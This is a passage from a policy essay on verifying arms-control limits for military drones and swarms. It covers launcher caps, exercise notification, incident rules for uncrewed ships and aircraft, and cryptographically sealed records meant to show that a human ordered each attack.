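In its rules for artillery, the CFE Treaty counted rocket launchers but put no limit on rockets, which are numerous, easy to store and used only once. An attack drone that destroys itself on impact resembles a rocket more than an aircraft, so there is a good case for counting its launcher rather than the drone itself.

The cap calculated earlier, 208 vehicles like China's Atlas launcher, would limit the first salvo to about 10,000 drones. Hidden spare drones would matter less than under a stockpile limit, because crews would have to reload before firing them. For launchers built into shipping containers, negotiators could adapt the rule for look-alikes and let inspectors require any container on a base to be opened. Inspectors could not check every container in a country's ports and rail yards this way. A launcher limit would also not cover quadcopters,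 which can take off from the ground.

Inspectors could count the ships and aircraft built to release drones, because these are large, few in number, and can be found at ports and airfields. But any van can carry quadcopters, and Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in 2025 without using a purpose-built military carrier.

Large drones would be the easiest to count. The CFE definition of a combat aircraft does not mention a pilot, so its wording already fits a fixed-wing drone that fires guided missiles, such as the American Reaper. These drones also need runways and hangars. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that features such as bomb bays, guns, or mounting points under the wings would show that a drone can carry weapons. Inspectors could look for these on a drone that its owner had declared unarmed. Altmann also suggests that states exchange photographs and dimensions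 of their uncrewed weapons, as they did for tanks.

Altmann would ideally use such checks to enforce a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles, but concedes that it is too late because around 40 countries already own armed drones. A cap on the number of large armed drones would require those countries to give up less, but it would do little to limit swarms, which mostly consist of smaller, cheaper drones.

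Mid-sized drones are the hardest cases. Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones, for example, are about 3.5 metres long and weigh around 200 kilograms. They are too big for a rucksack but small enough to build by the thousand and store in an ordinary warehouse. A cap could cover them if inspectors had much wider access than they did under the CFE Treaty, but it would still be easier to evade than a cap on Reapers.

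### Watching factories

Inspectors might also try to count drones as they leave the factory, as the Americans did with missiles at Votkinsk. This would go further than the CFE Treaty, which relied on inspections of military units and depots. Factory counting would suit large drones, since they come from a limited number of plants and leave in large crates or under their own power.

Even very good coverage would leave too many small drones uncounted. Suppose a country makes four million a year, and inspectors count every drone from the factories that make 80% of them. The remaining workshops would produce 800,000, or 80 times the allowance in the scale clause. The count could give useful warning that the country's industry was growing quickly, but it could not establish that the country was complying with the cap.

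### Counting drones in exercises

States could instead limit or announce large launches. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) ask whether future agreements on digital technology should regulate objects or behaviour. For small drones, behaviour is the better choice, because a launch of several hundred is much easier to notice than the same number stored in boxes.

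The Vienna Document's present thresholds would not help. If one soldier can control 200 drones, as Chinese state television reported, a large swarm exercise could take place with a tiny fraction of the 9,000 troops that trigger notice. A drone threshold might require states to give 42 days' notice if more than 100 armed drones, or unarmed drones of the same models, will take off within an hour, and to invite observers if more than 200 will. Observers on the range could count the launches with cameras and radar, without opening any drones.

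This would fit the scale clause's limit on launches. But a state could still store as many drones as it liked and practise with groups of 99. It could also use the exemption for exercises called without warning, unless a new rule removed it. The main benefit would be that a large launch without notice would stand out and give a neighbour reason to raise its alert, although the warning might last only minutes if the launch were a real attack.

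### Proposals to use the Vienna Document for drones and military AI

In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025) proposes applying several of the Document's measures to AI. States would exchange information on their budgets, research and doctrine for military AI. They would use the Document's existing contact points to explain accidents, such as a drone straying across a border after its navigation failed. They would also show one another's representatives new weapons that use AI, as they already must for major new weapons of other kinds.

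Miotto acknowledges that armed forces will not reveal the weaknesses of their software to rivals, and that even with full access, experts may be unable to establish how an AI system will behave. Russia's war has also destroyed the trust that an update would require. Miotto therefore proposes voluntary measures that focus on the equipment and how states deploy it, not on the software. OSCE states set some precedent for this between 2013 and 2016, when they adopted 16 voluntary measures on cyber security, a field with similar problems of secrecy.

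Miotto argues that if a state flies an AI-guided reconnaissance drone near a border, its neighbours may care more about why it is there than about how well its software works. That is plausible for a single unarmed drone, but with an armed swarm, the neighbours would also want to know whether it could attack without an order, which depends on the software. Demonstrations would be of limited use because the host chooses what to show. A state that showed its drones taking over one another's targets would have to count every drone of that model under the type rule from the previous section, so it would have good reason to leave that out.

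Miotto also expects states to find the observation of exercises too intrusive for military AI, which is a problem for the drone threshold above. The objection is stronger when observers want to learn how a swarm makes decisions than when they only count launches, but anyone close enough to count could also record the drones' radio signals. The host could keep observers a few kilometres away and let them use only cameras and radar it had approved.

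Shakirov, writing for a Russian research centre, made more modest suggestions. Russia could propose a regular workshop on military technology, and states could discuss using drones instead of crewed aircraft to survey exercises. At the time, Russia refused to update the Document except as part of a wider settlement with NATO.

Even if Russia returned, the Document would not require notice of swarm tests in China or the United States. China is not a member of the OSCE. The United States is, but the notification rules apply only in Europe and Central Asia.

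## Proposed rules for encounters with uncrewed ships and aircraft

States can announce exercises in advance, but drones also meet foreign forces on ordinary patrols. On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone on a surveillance flight in international airspace over the Black Sea. The fighters dumped fuel on it and flew in front of it several times before one struck its propeller, according to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023). The American operators then had to bring the drone down in the sea.

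Russia denied that its fighters had touched the drone. The American video clearly shows extremely aggressive flying, but not whether the pilots meant to hit the drone, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point. The harassment lasted nearly half an hour, and Moscow later gave both pilots medals, according to Almendron's *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, which reprints the opening of an article by the researcher Lauren Kahn.

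The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement defines an aircraft as manned, so it did not protect the Reaper. Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer who has made the most detailed proposals for closing such gaps, points out in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that the fighters' behaviour would have broken the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. But a wider definition might not have saved the Reaper. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Shugart's longer report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, concedes that confidence-building measures probably would not have prevented the collision, since they cannot stop a state that wants to violate them. The medals suggest that Moscow at least approved of what the pilots did.

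The other well-known case took place in the South China Sea in December 2016, when a Chinese naval ship picked up a US underwater drone while an American survey ship was trying to recover it. The Pentagon called the drone a sovereign vessel and demanded it back. China's defence ministry replied that its sailors had retrieved an unidentified device to protect passing ships, and China returned the drone within a week.

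Under a 2014 memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air, the two countries had already agreed not to board or salvage each other's military vessels without explicit consent. However, Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* notes that the memorandum seems to leave out uncrewed vessels, because it defines military vessels by referring to other documents, including Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 29 requires a warship to have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, and an underwater drone has neither on board.

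Shugart finds similar gaps elsewhere in the rules. The 2014 memorandum discourages shining a laser at the other side's personnel but does not address blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its link to its operator. A 2015 supplement on air encounters gives little guidance on how two uncrewed aircraft should avoid each other. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea excludes uncrewed vessels from its definition of warships. The ordinary collision regulations call for precautions that an uncrewed ship cannot take, such as posting a lookout.

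### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Two years before the Reaper collision, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement in a CNAS report (2021). States would write down how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near foreign forces. They would also share information about deployments in disputed areas and keep a channel open between their militaries, perhaps including a hotline, to deal with incidents as they happen. The agreement could be useful without being legally binding.

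Besides the 1972 agreement, Horowitz and Scharre draw on prize law, the European rules for warships and privateers that began in the 12th century. A captain at sea could not ask for instructions, so the rules set out in advance which ships the captain could attack, how ships should identify themselves, and how to treat a captured crew. An autonomous boat that has lost its radio link cannot get instructions either. Other states can compare its behavior with the rules, even though they cannot read its program.

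Horowitz and Scharre would prefer rules that a state harms itself by breaking. For example, a government could declare that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will return fire. If every government did the same and kept its word, no autonomous ship would start a battle. For a swarm, the declaration does not settle whether a shot at one boat allows the other 59 to fire, or how a boat would distinguish a hit from an engine explosion. Returning fire without human approval would also break the illustrative autonomy clause.

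Prize law also shows that a rule can fail when obeying it puts vessels at risk. Submarines in the First World War could obey prize law only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and attempts to regulate them failed. A swarm that must wait for the other side to fire first might lose many of its boats in that first attack, so its owner would be similarly tempted to ignore the rule.

After the Reaper collision, Kahn (2023) argued that states should negotiate an agreement of this kind without waiting for a serious accident. American personnel controlled the Reaper until it crashed. With an autonomous drone, it may be unclear who is responsible, and states have no established procedure for finding out or for calming the dispute. Kahn thinks the timing is good because militaries have begun to use the technology but have not settled on its form. The submarine case supports acting early. But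 if nobody knows how future swarms will operate, early rules will have to be fairly general, which makes them easier to dispute.

### Shugart's three steps

The CNAS report focuses on the United States and China, and on measures that could take effect within about five to fifteen years. It recommends three steps.

1. The United States declares that it will apply the existing rules to its own uncrewed ships and aircraft. Allies that have accepted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, such as Australia, Japan and the Philippines, make similar declarations. All of them keep the right to suspend the measures at any time.
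2. The United States and China make small changes to their existing agreements to cover uncrewed vehicles. Either side can suspend these too.
3. The two countries negotiate a fuller agreement with new rules written for uncrewed vehicles.

The third step includes radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft could contact an uncrewed vehicle or at least its operator. Neither side would blind the other's navigation and collision-avoidance sensors or interfere with its control links. Shugart also wants standard signals so that a crew meeting an unfamiliar drone would know what its lights and broadcasts meant.

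Horowitz and Scharre had suggested going further and marking each vehicle with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal to show how autonomous it is. They cautioned that a state might have reasons to use a false marking, and that even markings used in good faith could mislead, because a vehicle can switch between modes and "levels of autonomy" have no agreed meaning. Operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems, so a foreign crew could easily misread a marking.

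Some areas could be closed to armed drones. Horowitz and Scharre note that the most dangerous places for an incident are often disputed territory, and a government may fear that staying out would weaken its claim. Shugart therefore expects no agreement on permanent zones. Instead, the two sides would define in advance what kinds of area could become zones where uncrewed vehicles must be unarmed, and one or both would announce the zones when tension rose. This postpones the argument over territory from peacetime to a crisis.

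Either side would also announce when a vehicle had "gone rogue", meaning that its operator no longer had effective control over it.

Finally, the proposed agreement would bar both countries from putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or submarines. Either country could exempt its uncrewed vehicles from every other measure for as long as it needed, but not from this one. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar ban that would cover only vehicles that can return, not missiles or torpedoes. To their knowledge, no nuclear state had deployed such a vehicle by 2021, so the ban would require states to give up little. US generals had also said they wanted people aboard nuclear bombers. A state that relies on hiding its weapons at sea might find the ban harder to accept, and Russian officials had raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber.

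### What the other side could check

The CNAS report argues that rules are more likely to last if they concern things the other side can verify. Otherwise each side may suspect violations that never happened. The table lists the report's examples of what the other side can and cannot verify, grouped by subject.

| Subject | Verifiable | Not readily verifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Whether some vehicles are armed, and with what | Whether nuclear weapons are aboard |
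| Numbers | How many observable vehicles are operating in an area | How many vehicles a state has deployed to the area |
| Behaviour | Position, speed, altitude and conduct in routine encounters | What a vehicle will do if a ship attacks it or comes too close |
| Identity | Markings, lights and broadcasts | Which state controls it, and whether a contractor operates it |
| Control | | Whether a person or a program is steering |
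| Response | | How a state will react to losing the vehicle |

The two entries on numbers are consistent because they refer to different counts. A destroyer can count the boats on its radar, but this gives only a minimum, because others may be too small or too stealthily shaped to show up, or may be waiting behind an island.

Suppose a state has agreed to deploy no more than 50 boats in a strait but sends 60, and a patrol has an 80% chance of detecting each one, independently of the others. The patrol will detect 48 on average, and almost 80% of the time it will count 50 or fewer, so the state will appear to be complying. A count above 50 would prove a violation if the patrol had not counted any boat twice, but no count could prove compliance. The problem is smaller close to a ship, so the verifiable items should include a cap on boats within five kilometres of a foreign warship, like the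 one suggested earlier, but not a limit for the whole strait.

One proposal would require autonomous vehicles to identify themselves with an agreed marking, such as a light on a boat. Outside observers could see the light but could not tell whether the boat was actually operating autonomously, a problem also shown in the entries on markings and control. Position broadcasts are easier to verify because a ship can compare them with its own radar.

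The nuclear ban does not meet the report's standard, because it is the only rule that neither side could suspend, yet neither could readily check it. Inspectors would have to bring a radiation detector close to each vehicle, as they did with missile canisters under the INF Treaty, and nobody would be aboard a drone to let them on. The United States also has a long-standing policy of not discussing whether particular ships carry nuclear weapons. Without verification, the ban would depend on both governments already wanting to keep people close to their nuclear weapons, which is a fairly good reason to expect compliance.

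China may object to verification. Some Chinese experts believe that the United States misused arms control inspections to gain access to Soviet society. Beijing also tends to see trust as a condition for verification, while Western governments hope that verification will create trust. China prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones, so the multilateral Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea may be an easier starting point than a new agreement with Washington.

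### Sixty boats and a destroyer

Suppose 60 armed uncrewed boats are patrolling international waters when another country's destroyer approaches. Ten of the boats lose contact with their operator 10 kilometres from the ship and continue towards it at 30 knots, which would bring them to it in just under 11 minutes. The number of boats is invented, but the mission is realistic. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command describes a 2026 exercise in which several uncrewed boats steered themselves, watched an area of sea and alerted soldiers to possible threats.

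| Proposed rule | The boats' navy | The destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| Information on deployments | Announces the patrol beforehand | Can ask questions through the military channel |
| Signals and broadcasts | Gives every boat standard lights and a broadcast identity | Compares the broadcasts with its radar |
| Working frequency | Has someone ready to answer for all 60 boats | Calls the operator if a boat's behaviour is unclear |
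| No blinding or interference | Avoids jamming any drones the destroyer has launched | Does not dazzle the boats' cameras or jam their links |
| Unarmed zone, if announced | Removes the weapons or keeps the boats out | Looks for visible weapons |
| Notice of lost control | Identifies the ten boats and warns the ship | Treats their approach as a possible fault |
| No salvage without consent | Decides whether to allow a recovery | Leaves any drifting boats in the water |
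| No nuclear weapons | Puts none aboard | Has to trust the other navy |

The rule against jamming would be hard for the destroyer's captain to accept. Jamming might stop the ten boats without anyone firing a shot, but it might also cut the links to the other 50, so the operator could not call them back. The boats' navy might suspect that jamming had caused the first ten failures. The captain would have under 11 minutes to weigh this. An agreement would need to state whether the rule still applies to a boat on a collision course.

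Checking that the boats in an unarmed zone carry no weapons would take longer than the encounter lasts. If a sailor with binoculars needed 30 seconds per boat, examining 60 boats would take half an hour, and the sailor still could not see a weapon inside a closed hull.

The salvage rule raises the same question as China's explanation in 2016, which is whether a navy may collect another navy's drone because it endangers shipping. If the ten boats stopped and drifted across a shipping lane, they would endanger other vessels, and the destroyer might be the only ship able to remove them. A blanket ban on salvage would leave them there, but a safety exception would give any navy an excuse to collect a rival's drone and examine it. The owner could reduce this conflict by giving or refusing consent within a set time, and by sending its own ship if it refused.

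### Why lost control needs its own signal

The collision regulations already have a signal for a ship that cannot manoeuvre normally because of an exceptional circumstance, such as an engine failure. The ship shows two red lights, one above the other, at night and two black balls by day. This signal doesn't fit the ten boats, which can still steer and may be avoiding collisions and exchanging messages with the other 50. But no one can tell them to turn back anymore, and no light in the present rules indicates that.

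Two accidents in US Navy tests in 2025 show how quickly such information could matter. Reuters reported that during a test off California, one drone boat stalled and another hit its side and passed over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a different drone boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between onboard systems and separate autonomous control software.

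Everyone involved in those tests was on the same side and knew that the boats were experimental, but the crew of a foreign destroyer would not have known this. If a drone boat two kilometres away turned towards the ship at 30 knots, it would arrive in about two minutes and ten seconds, and the crew would see the same thing whether a bug or an order had caused the turn. A warning passed from the operator through both countries' headquarters to the ship would probably come too late. An automatic broadcast from the boat would be faster. It would work well when the fault is a broken link, because the boat can detect the loss of signal. It might fail in a case like the towing accident, where the faulty software may not detect the fault.

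A state could also abuse the signal by sending ten boats at a destroyer, announcing that it had lost control of them, and watching how the ship reacted. The CNAS report warns that an adversary may provoke an uncrewed vehicle to learn how its owner has programmed it, and a crew's response to a false alarm would be just as informative.

The rules could require each navy to declare in advance what its uncrewed boats do when they lose contact with their operators, such as stopping within one minute. A destroyer that met the boats could then compare their behavior with the declaration. If the boats kept coming after the minute had passed, that would not prove bad faith, since the stopping mechanism could have failed too, but the navy would find it hard to excuse several such cases at a yearly meeting. The declaration would have a military disadvantage, because it would tell rivals how to stop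 the boats by jamming them.

### Testing the rules in a simulated crisis

In 2023, CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested Shugart's draft proposals in a tabletop exercise run by Hoover's Jacquelyn Schneider. The invited experts included senior US policymakers, military officers, diplomats, academics and staff from AI companies. Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund the project, sent someone who later described the exercise.

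The game was set in 2030. China was holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States had sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Both sides had many autonomous vehicles in the area and seemed close to war. The organizers divided the players into groups and gave the groups different sets of confidence-building measures that, in the scenario, the two countries had agreed to before the crisis. Each group then considered how events might unfold.

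According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China refused them, or accepted and then ignored them. Shugart told the magazine that the rules would impose little burden, because the United States would probably program its vehicles to behave that way anyway, and that a public declaration would put pressure on Beijing. Shugart also said that even if Chinese drones behaved dangerously, careful American ones would make accidents less likely, just as a careful driver has fewer accidents among reckless ones.

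The comparison with driving works for accidents but less well for harassment, because reckless drivers don't usually study who will give way. If American boats always turned aside at a known distance, Chinese boats could push them out of an area without touching them. The right to suspend the rules would help, though using it during an encounter could look like preparation for a fight.

Shugart also reports from the exercise that the measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, partly because governments may find it useful to leave drones unprotected. Shooting one down is a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, stronger than a protest but less dangerous than killing a crew. Iran's destruction of a US drone in 2019 had roughly that effect. A government that wants this option has a reason to set the rules aside in a crisis, when an accident would be most dangerous.

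The game is weak evidence for either conclusion. Neither Breaking Defense nor Founders Pledge reports how outcomes differed between groups with more and fewer measures, which the exercise was designed to compare. Experts who know they are playing may also take more or fewer risks than real commanders would. The border between India and China is a better precedent for partial success. Agreements to restrict arms there did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, but the soldiers fought mostly with fists and clubs instead of guns, so the agreements may have limited the deaths. Some Indian observers say both sides have since violated the agreements regularly.

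### Slow progress on civilian rules and military talks

Shugart's proposals rely on two civilian bodies, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the International Civil Aviation Organization, to update the general rules for ships and aircraft. Both were still working on drafts in early 2024. According to the CNAS report, the IMO planned voluntary guidance on autonomous ships for 2025 and mandatory rules for 2028. By 2025 it had fallen behind and was aiming to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and bring a mandatory one into force in 2032. That code is for cargo ships, so navies could copy from it but would not have to follow it. The main convention on civil aviation likewise exempts military aircraft.

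Direct talks would therefore matter more for armed swarms. Shugart writes that Beijing tends to treat military contacts as a reward for good American behaviour, whereas Washington considers them most useful when relations are bad. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that he and China's defence minister had agreed to set up military channels to prevent and calm incidents. Either navy could use such a channel to warn the other about ten runaway boats, provided they had already agreed how to identify the boats and who would have the authority to answer.

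## Sealed records to prove that a human ordered each attack

A ship's crew cannot tell whether a person or a program is steering the drones around it, and often still cannot tell after an attack. In March 2021, a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) recounts that the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way but acknowledged that Turkish systems could do it. Such allegations are hard to settle because the damage looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

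*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a way to produce evidence that a human ordered each attack. Gubrud and Altmann wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who favour a ban on autonomous weapons. They assume that no advance inspection can show that a drone is unable to attack on its own, because the owner could change its software after the inspectors left.

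The scheme therefore checks after an attack whether a human ordered it, and places no limit on what a drone's software can do. Altmann restated the idea in 2024, after a US national commission had called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Fujimoto and Benz more recently supported the premise, noting that the methods researchers are developing to work out what happens inside neural networks cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

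### What the console and the weapon record

A treaty would require states to record every attack by a remotely operated weapon and to register all such weapons with an international body. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The operator and the responsible commander each have an identity code, perhaps stored in a physical key that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. The operator's console saves the video and data on the screen, the commands, the identity codes, and a second video showing the operator's hands on the controls. The recording runs from just before the operator selects a target until shortly after the order to attack.
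3. A device on the console computes a hash of this record and stores it with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be public.
4. A second glass box on the weapon detects the shot or missile launch. It stores the time and a hash of the weapon's own data.
5. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its hash and time to the weapon's glass box, as evidence that the two were in contact.
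6. Inspectors periodically download the hashes and times and check that the glass boxes work. Altmann later added that they could download the hashes remotely from a national server.
7. When the information no longer matters to the fighting, the international body can ask for the original record of an attack. Altmann expects a delay of months, but not much more than a year. The body computes the hash again and compares it with the one it already holds.

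A hash seals the record because changing even one bit of a file produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The state keeps the footage, but once the inspectors have the hash, any edit to the footage will show.

The table follows one invented attack by a drone that fires a missile.

| Time | Event | Stored in |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:09.0 | A vehicle appears on the operator's screen | Console record |
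| 14:03:17.5 | The operator selects the vehicle | Console record |
| 14:03:21.0 | The operator orders the attack | Console record; time also in the console's glass box |
| 14:03:21.4 | The missile leaves the drone | Weapon record; time also in the weapon's glass box |
| 14:03:23.0 | The console record ends | Hash in the console's glass box, then in the weapon's |

At first the inspectors hold only two hashes and two times. The times place the order 0.4 seconds before the launch, which is consistent with the order having caused it. If the inspectors later obtain the console record, they can also see that the vehicle was on the screen for 12 seconds before the operator gave the order.

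The comparison works only if the two clocks agree. A clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day, which is enough to make the launch appear to come before the order. Satellite navigation signals could correct the clocks, but armies often jam those signals. The glass boxes would therefore need to compare their clocks whenever they are in contact.

Gubrud and Altmann want a state to be able to reveal only selected details of an attack. This is difficult with a single hash, because inspectors need the whole file to recompute it. The console could instead hash the screen video, the hand video and the commands separately, but it would first have to add a long random number to each part. Otherwise, if there were only 10,000 possible operator codes, someone who held the hash could try codes until one matched.

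Anyone who broke into the database would also learn when an offensive began and how many consoles took part, because it would list times from each console. Gubrud and Altmann write that an intruder would find only "strings of gibberish", but this is true only of the hashes.

### Drones destroyed in the attack

Many small attack drones explode on impact, so inspectors could not download data from them. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station immediately before the attack. The station would store the data and compute both hashes.

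This solves the problem of the lost drone but weakens the check. When both hashes come from the control station, a state can forge an attack record by tampering only with equipment there, whereas when a drone survives, the state has to tamper with two glass boxes, one of which may be hundreds of kilometres away. The drone also cannot confirm what it hit, since it sends its last message before the impact.

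For swarms, however, inspecting control stations may be the only practical option, because most small drones would be gone before an inspector could examine them. Altmann expects the scheme's extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of the weapons, which is plausible for a large drone such as the Reaper. But if a glass box cost $20, fitting one to each of the roughly four million drones Ukraine makes in a year would cost about $80 million.

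### Ten operators and 300 attacks

Suppose that a swarm carries out 300 attacks in 60 seconds, and that its 10 operators must approve each attack separately. The average time available is

time per decision = operators × duration ÷ attacks = 10 × 60 ÷ 300 = 2 seconds

An operator has those two seconds to look at the picture, judge whether the target is lawful and give the order. Allowing 10 seconds per decision would require 50 operators or stretch the attack to five minutes. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that when software produces a list of targets quickly, a pilot may not notice that it has wrongly marked a civilian aircraft as a threat.

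Inspectors could notice this pace without seeing any footage, because the glass box on each of the 10 consoles would list 30 orders in the same minute. A treaty could have the international body automatically ask for the records whenever orders exceed a set rate.

The state under attack could also look for two signs that Altmann suggests: a reaction that seems too fast for a human, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than its operators could realistically control. Suppose the 300 drones split into 60 groups of five, each attacking a different place and responding separately to the defenders. If one operator can direct two groups at a time, the attack needs 30 operators. The defenders cannot see how many operators there were, but they could ask the international body to obtain the records, which would identify them.

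The number of groups is a reason to investigate but not proof, since the drones may only be following routes set in advance. It is also unclear how many drones one person can handle. DroneDJ describes trials by Oregon State University and the US military's research agency in which one operator oversaw at least 100 drones. The team's leader, Julie Adams, said the commanders "weren't physically driving each individual vehicle". Supervising the movements of 100 drones is much easier than judging 100 targets, so the trials don't show that one person could approve that many attacks.

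### Auditing a sample of attacks

Ukraine's drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, and its forces recorded each strike, according to the President of Ukraine's *Today, More Than 80% of Enemy Targets Are Destroyed by Drones* (2026). Units earn points for confirmed hits and exchange them for equipment. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). In one case, these came from the attack drone and a surveillance drone that filmed the result. Units upload their videos to Delta, a military data system, and teams from two government agencies check them, according to the Ukrainian news outlet NV.

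These videos are evidence of what a drone hit, but not of who chose the target. Units also have little reason to submit videos of attacks that missed, which a treaty would have to cover. But the Ukrainian system suggests that the volume of records would be manageable. At 80 bytes per attack, the hashes and times for 820,000 attacks would take about 66 megabytes.

The international body wouldn't need to check every record. By the same sampling formula as for tank inspections, if 1% of attacks had no human order, a random audit of 300 attacks would have a 95% chance of including at least one such attack (1 − 0.99^300). The chance is almost the same whether the state carried out 30,000 attacks or 820,000. This calculation assumes that every attack left a record.

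A random audit is much less likely to expose a brief violation. If a state let 300 drones attack on their own in a single minute and obeyed the rules in its other 819,700 attacks that year, an audit of 300 random attacks would have about a 10% chance of finding a violation. Sampling the busiest minutes more heavily would raise that chance.

Altmann would also allow challenge requests when there are doubts about a particular attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. It allows challenge inspections, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that no state has ever had to undergo one. A random request involves no accusation, so it may be easier for the international body to make and for the state to accept.

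### Attacks that leave no record

The simplest way to cheat is to use drones that the state never registered. If these have no connection to a monitored console, they produce no hashes for inspectors to collect.

Gubrud and Altmann reply that effective autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide. This difficulty is a weaker safeguard for small drones than for large ones, because engineers can test much of a swarm's software in simulations or indoors. The victim's observations might help more. If a base recorded 300 explosions in a minute but the attacker's consoles had logged no orders around that time, the attacker would have to explain the discrepancy.

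During intense fighting, the comparison would be less useful because the hashes and times do not show where an attack occurred. At Ukraine's 2025 rate, a new entry would appear every 38 seconds on average, so an undeclared attack would often coincide with a declared one somewhere else. The international body would need to request all the records from around that time to find out whether any matched.

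Inspectors can also check wrecks if every registered drone carries a serial number. If 5% of a state's drones were unregistered, a random sample of 60 wrecks would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample is unlikely to be random, though, and the enemy usually reaches the wrecks first. An army that wanted to discredit its opponent could remove a few serial numbers before calling the inspectors.

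A state could also delete the record of a registered attack. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a defence against this that links each new entry in a warhead's history to the one before, so a state cannot change the history later without breaking the chain. A console's glass box could link its attack records in the same way.

### What counts as a human decision

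Even an unaltered record may show a staged scene. A program could choose the target and give the order while the console saved a false video of an operator's hands. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. They aim to make the evidence hard to forge. A forger would need a hand video that matched the events on the screen before the glass box computed the hash, perhaps within seconds. Software that generates video has made this easier since 2013, so the camera would probably have to be part of the glass box.

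Employing real people who approve whatever the software suggests would be cheaper. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people defer to a machine. In the first experiment, 135 participants saw a quick series of pictures marked as containing enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one picture had been marked. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

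The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed, participants changed their answer 58% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. They could take as long as they liked over the final picture, which suggests that a minimum decision time would not be enough to ensure independent judgment. Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to imitate real military procedures, and it was hard enough that many participants were unsure of their first answer.

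Trained personnel may do better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less likely to rely too much on an algorithm's advice when identifying a military target. Kahn and colleagues think training may be the reason but cannot prove it.

The records could expose some automatic approval if consoles also saved the targets that operators rejected. An operator who approved all 3,000 of a program's suggestions would deserve more suspicion than one who rejected 200 of them. In the Pentagon's Swarm Forge trials, commanders rejected the software's proposal to attack parked pickup trucks. The 2013 scheme would not have recorded that rejection, because it seals only the records of attacks.

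Sealed timestamps might also settle disputes about how long people spend on these decisions. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli program that identifies suspected combatants, said operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues consider those reports probably wrong, and attribute the controversy to how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. The US campaign against Iran in 2026 led to a similar disagreement. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the speed of target selection worries many observers, while Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) calls the idea that humans are no longer involved a misunderstanding.

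However, a console record begins only shortly before the operator selects a target. If a program put a building on a target list the previous day, the record may not show how it got there. To address this, Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment or target recognition, and otherwise to hold fire. This standard would rule out the procedure in Swarm Forge, where software may find a target and a human then confirms it. Armed forces would more readily accept a treaty that allowed this procedure, but inspectors would have more trouble distinguishing a real decision from a formality.

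One order can also cover many targets. A 2012 Pentagon directive defined target selection as deciding to engage an individual target or "a specific group of targets". Gubrud and Altmann ask whether an operator with only one group to choose from could simply say "Go". They suggest that a treaty might require one deliberate action to select a target whenever there is any ambiguity, and another to start the attack.

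In Auterion's demonstration, a console record would have shown the operator marking five aim points and then authorizing all five strikes with one button. The treaty would have to specify whether that counts as one approval or five. For Swarmer's attacks in Ukraine, the screen video would show whether the operator has seen the trench before giving the command to engage, which public accounts leave unclear.

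If each order had to name a particular drone, the same records could help verify the self-organization clause. They would show whether drone B had struck a target the operator assigned to drone A. They would be less useful if the drones divided up the targets themselves and the operator then approved the whole list.

Some defensive weapons would be exempt because people react too slowly to operate them. Gubrud and Altmann would let a weapon fire automatically at incoming missiles or shells if it protected a place or vehicle with people in it and a human supervised it. The weapon could never attack people automatically. The armed boats in the previous section would not qualify, because nobody is aboard them. Sauer argues in *Stepping back from the brink* that the right degree of control depends on the situation. A frigate's defences can fire automatically for short periods at missiles over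 open sea and still be under human control, but a tank gun in a city would need a human decision for every shell.

### Jamming and wartime secrecy

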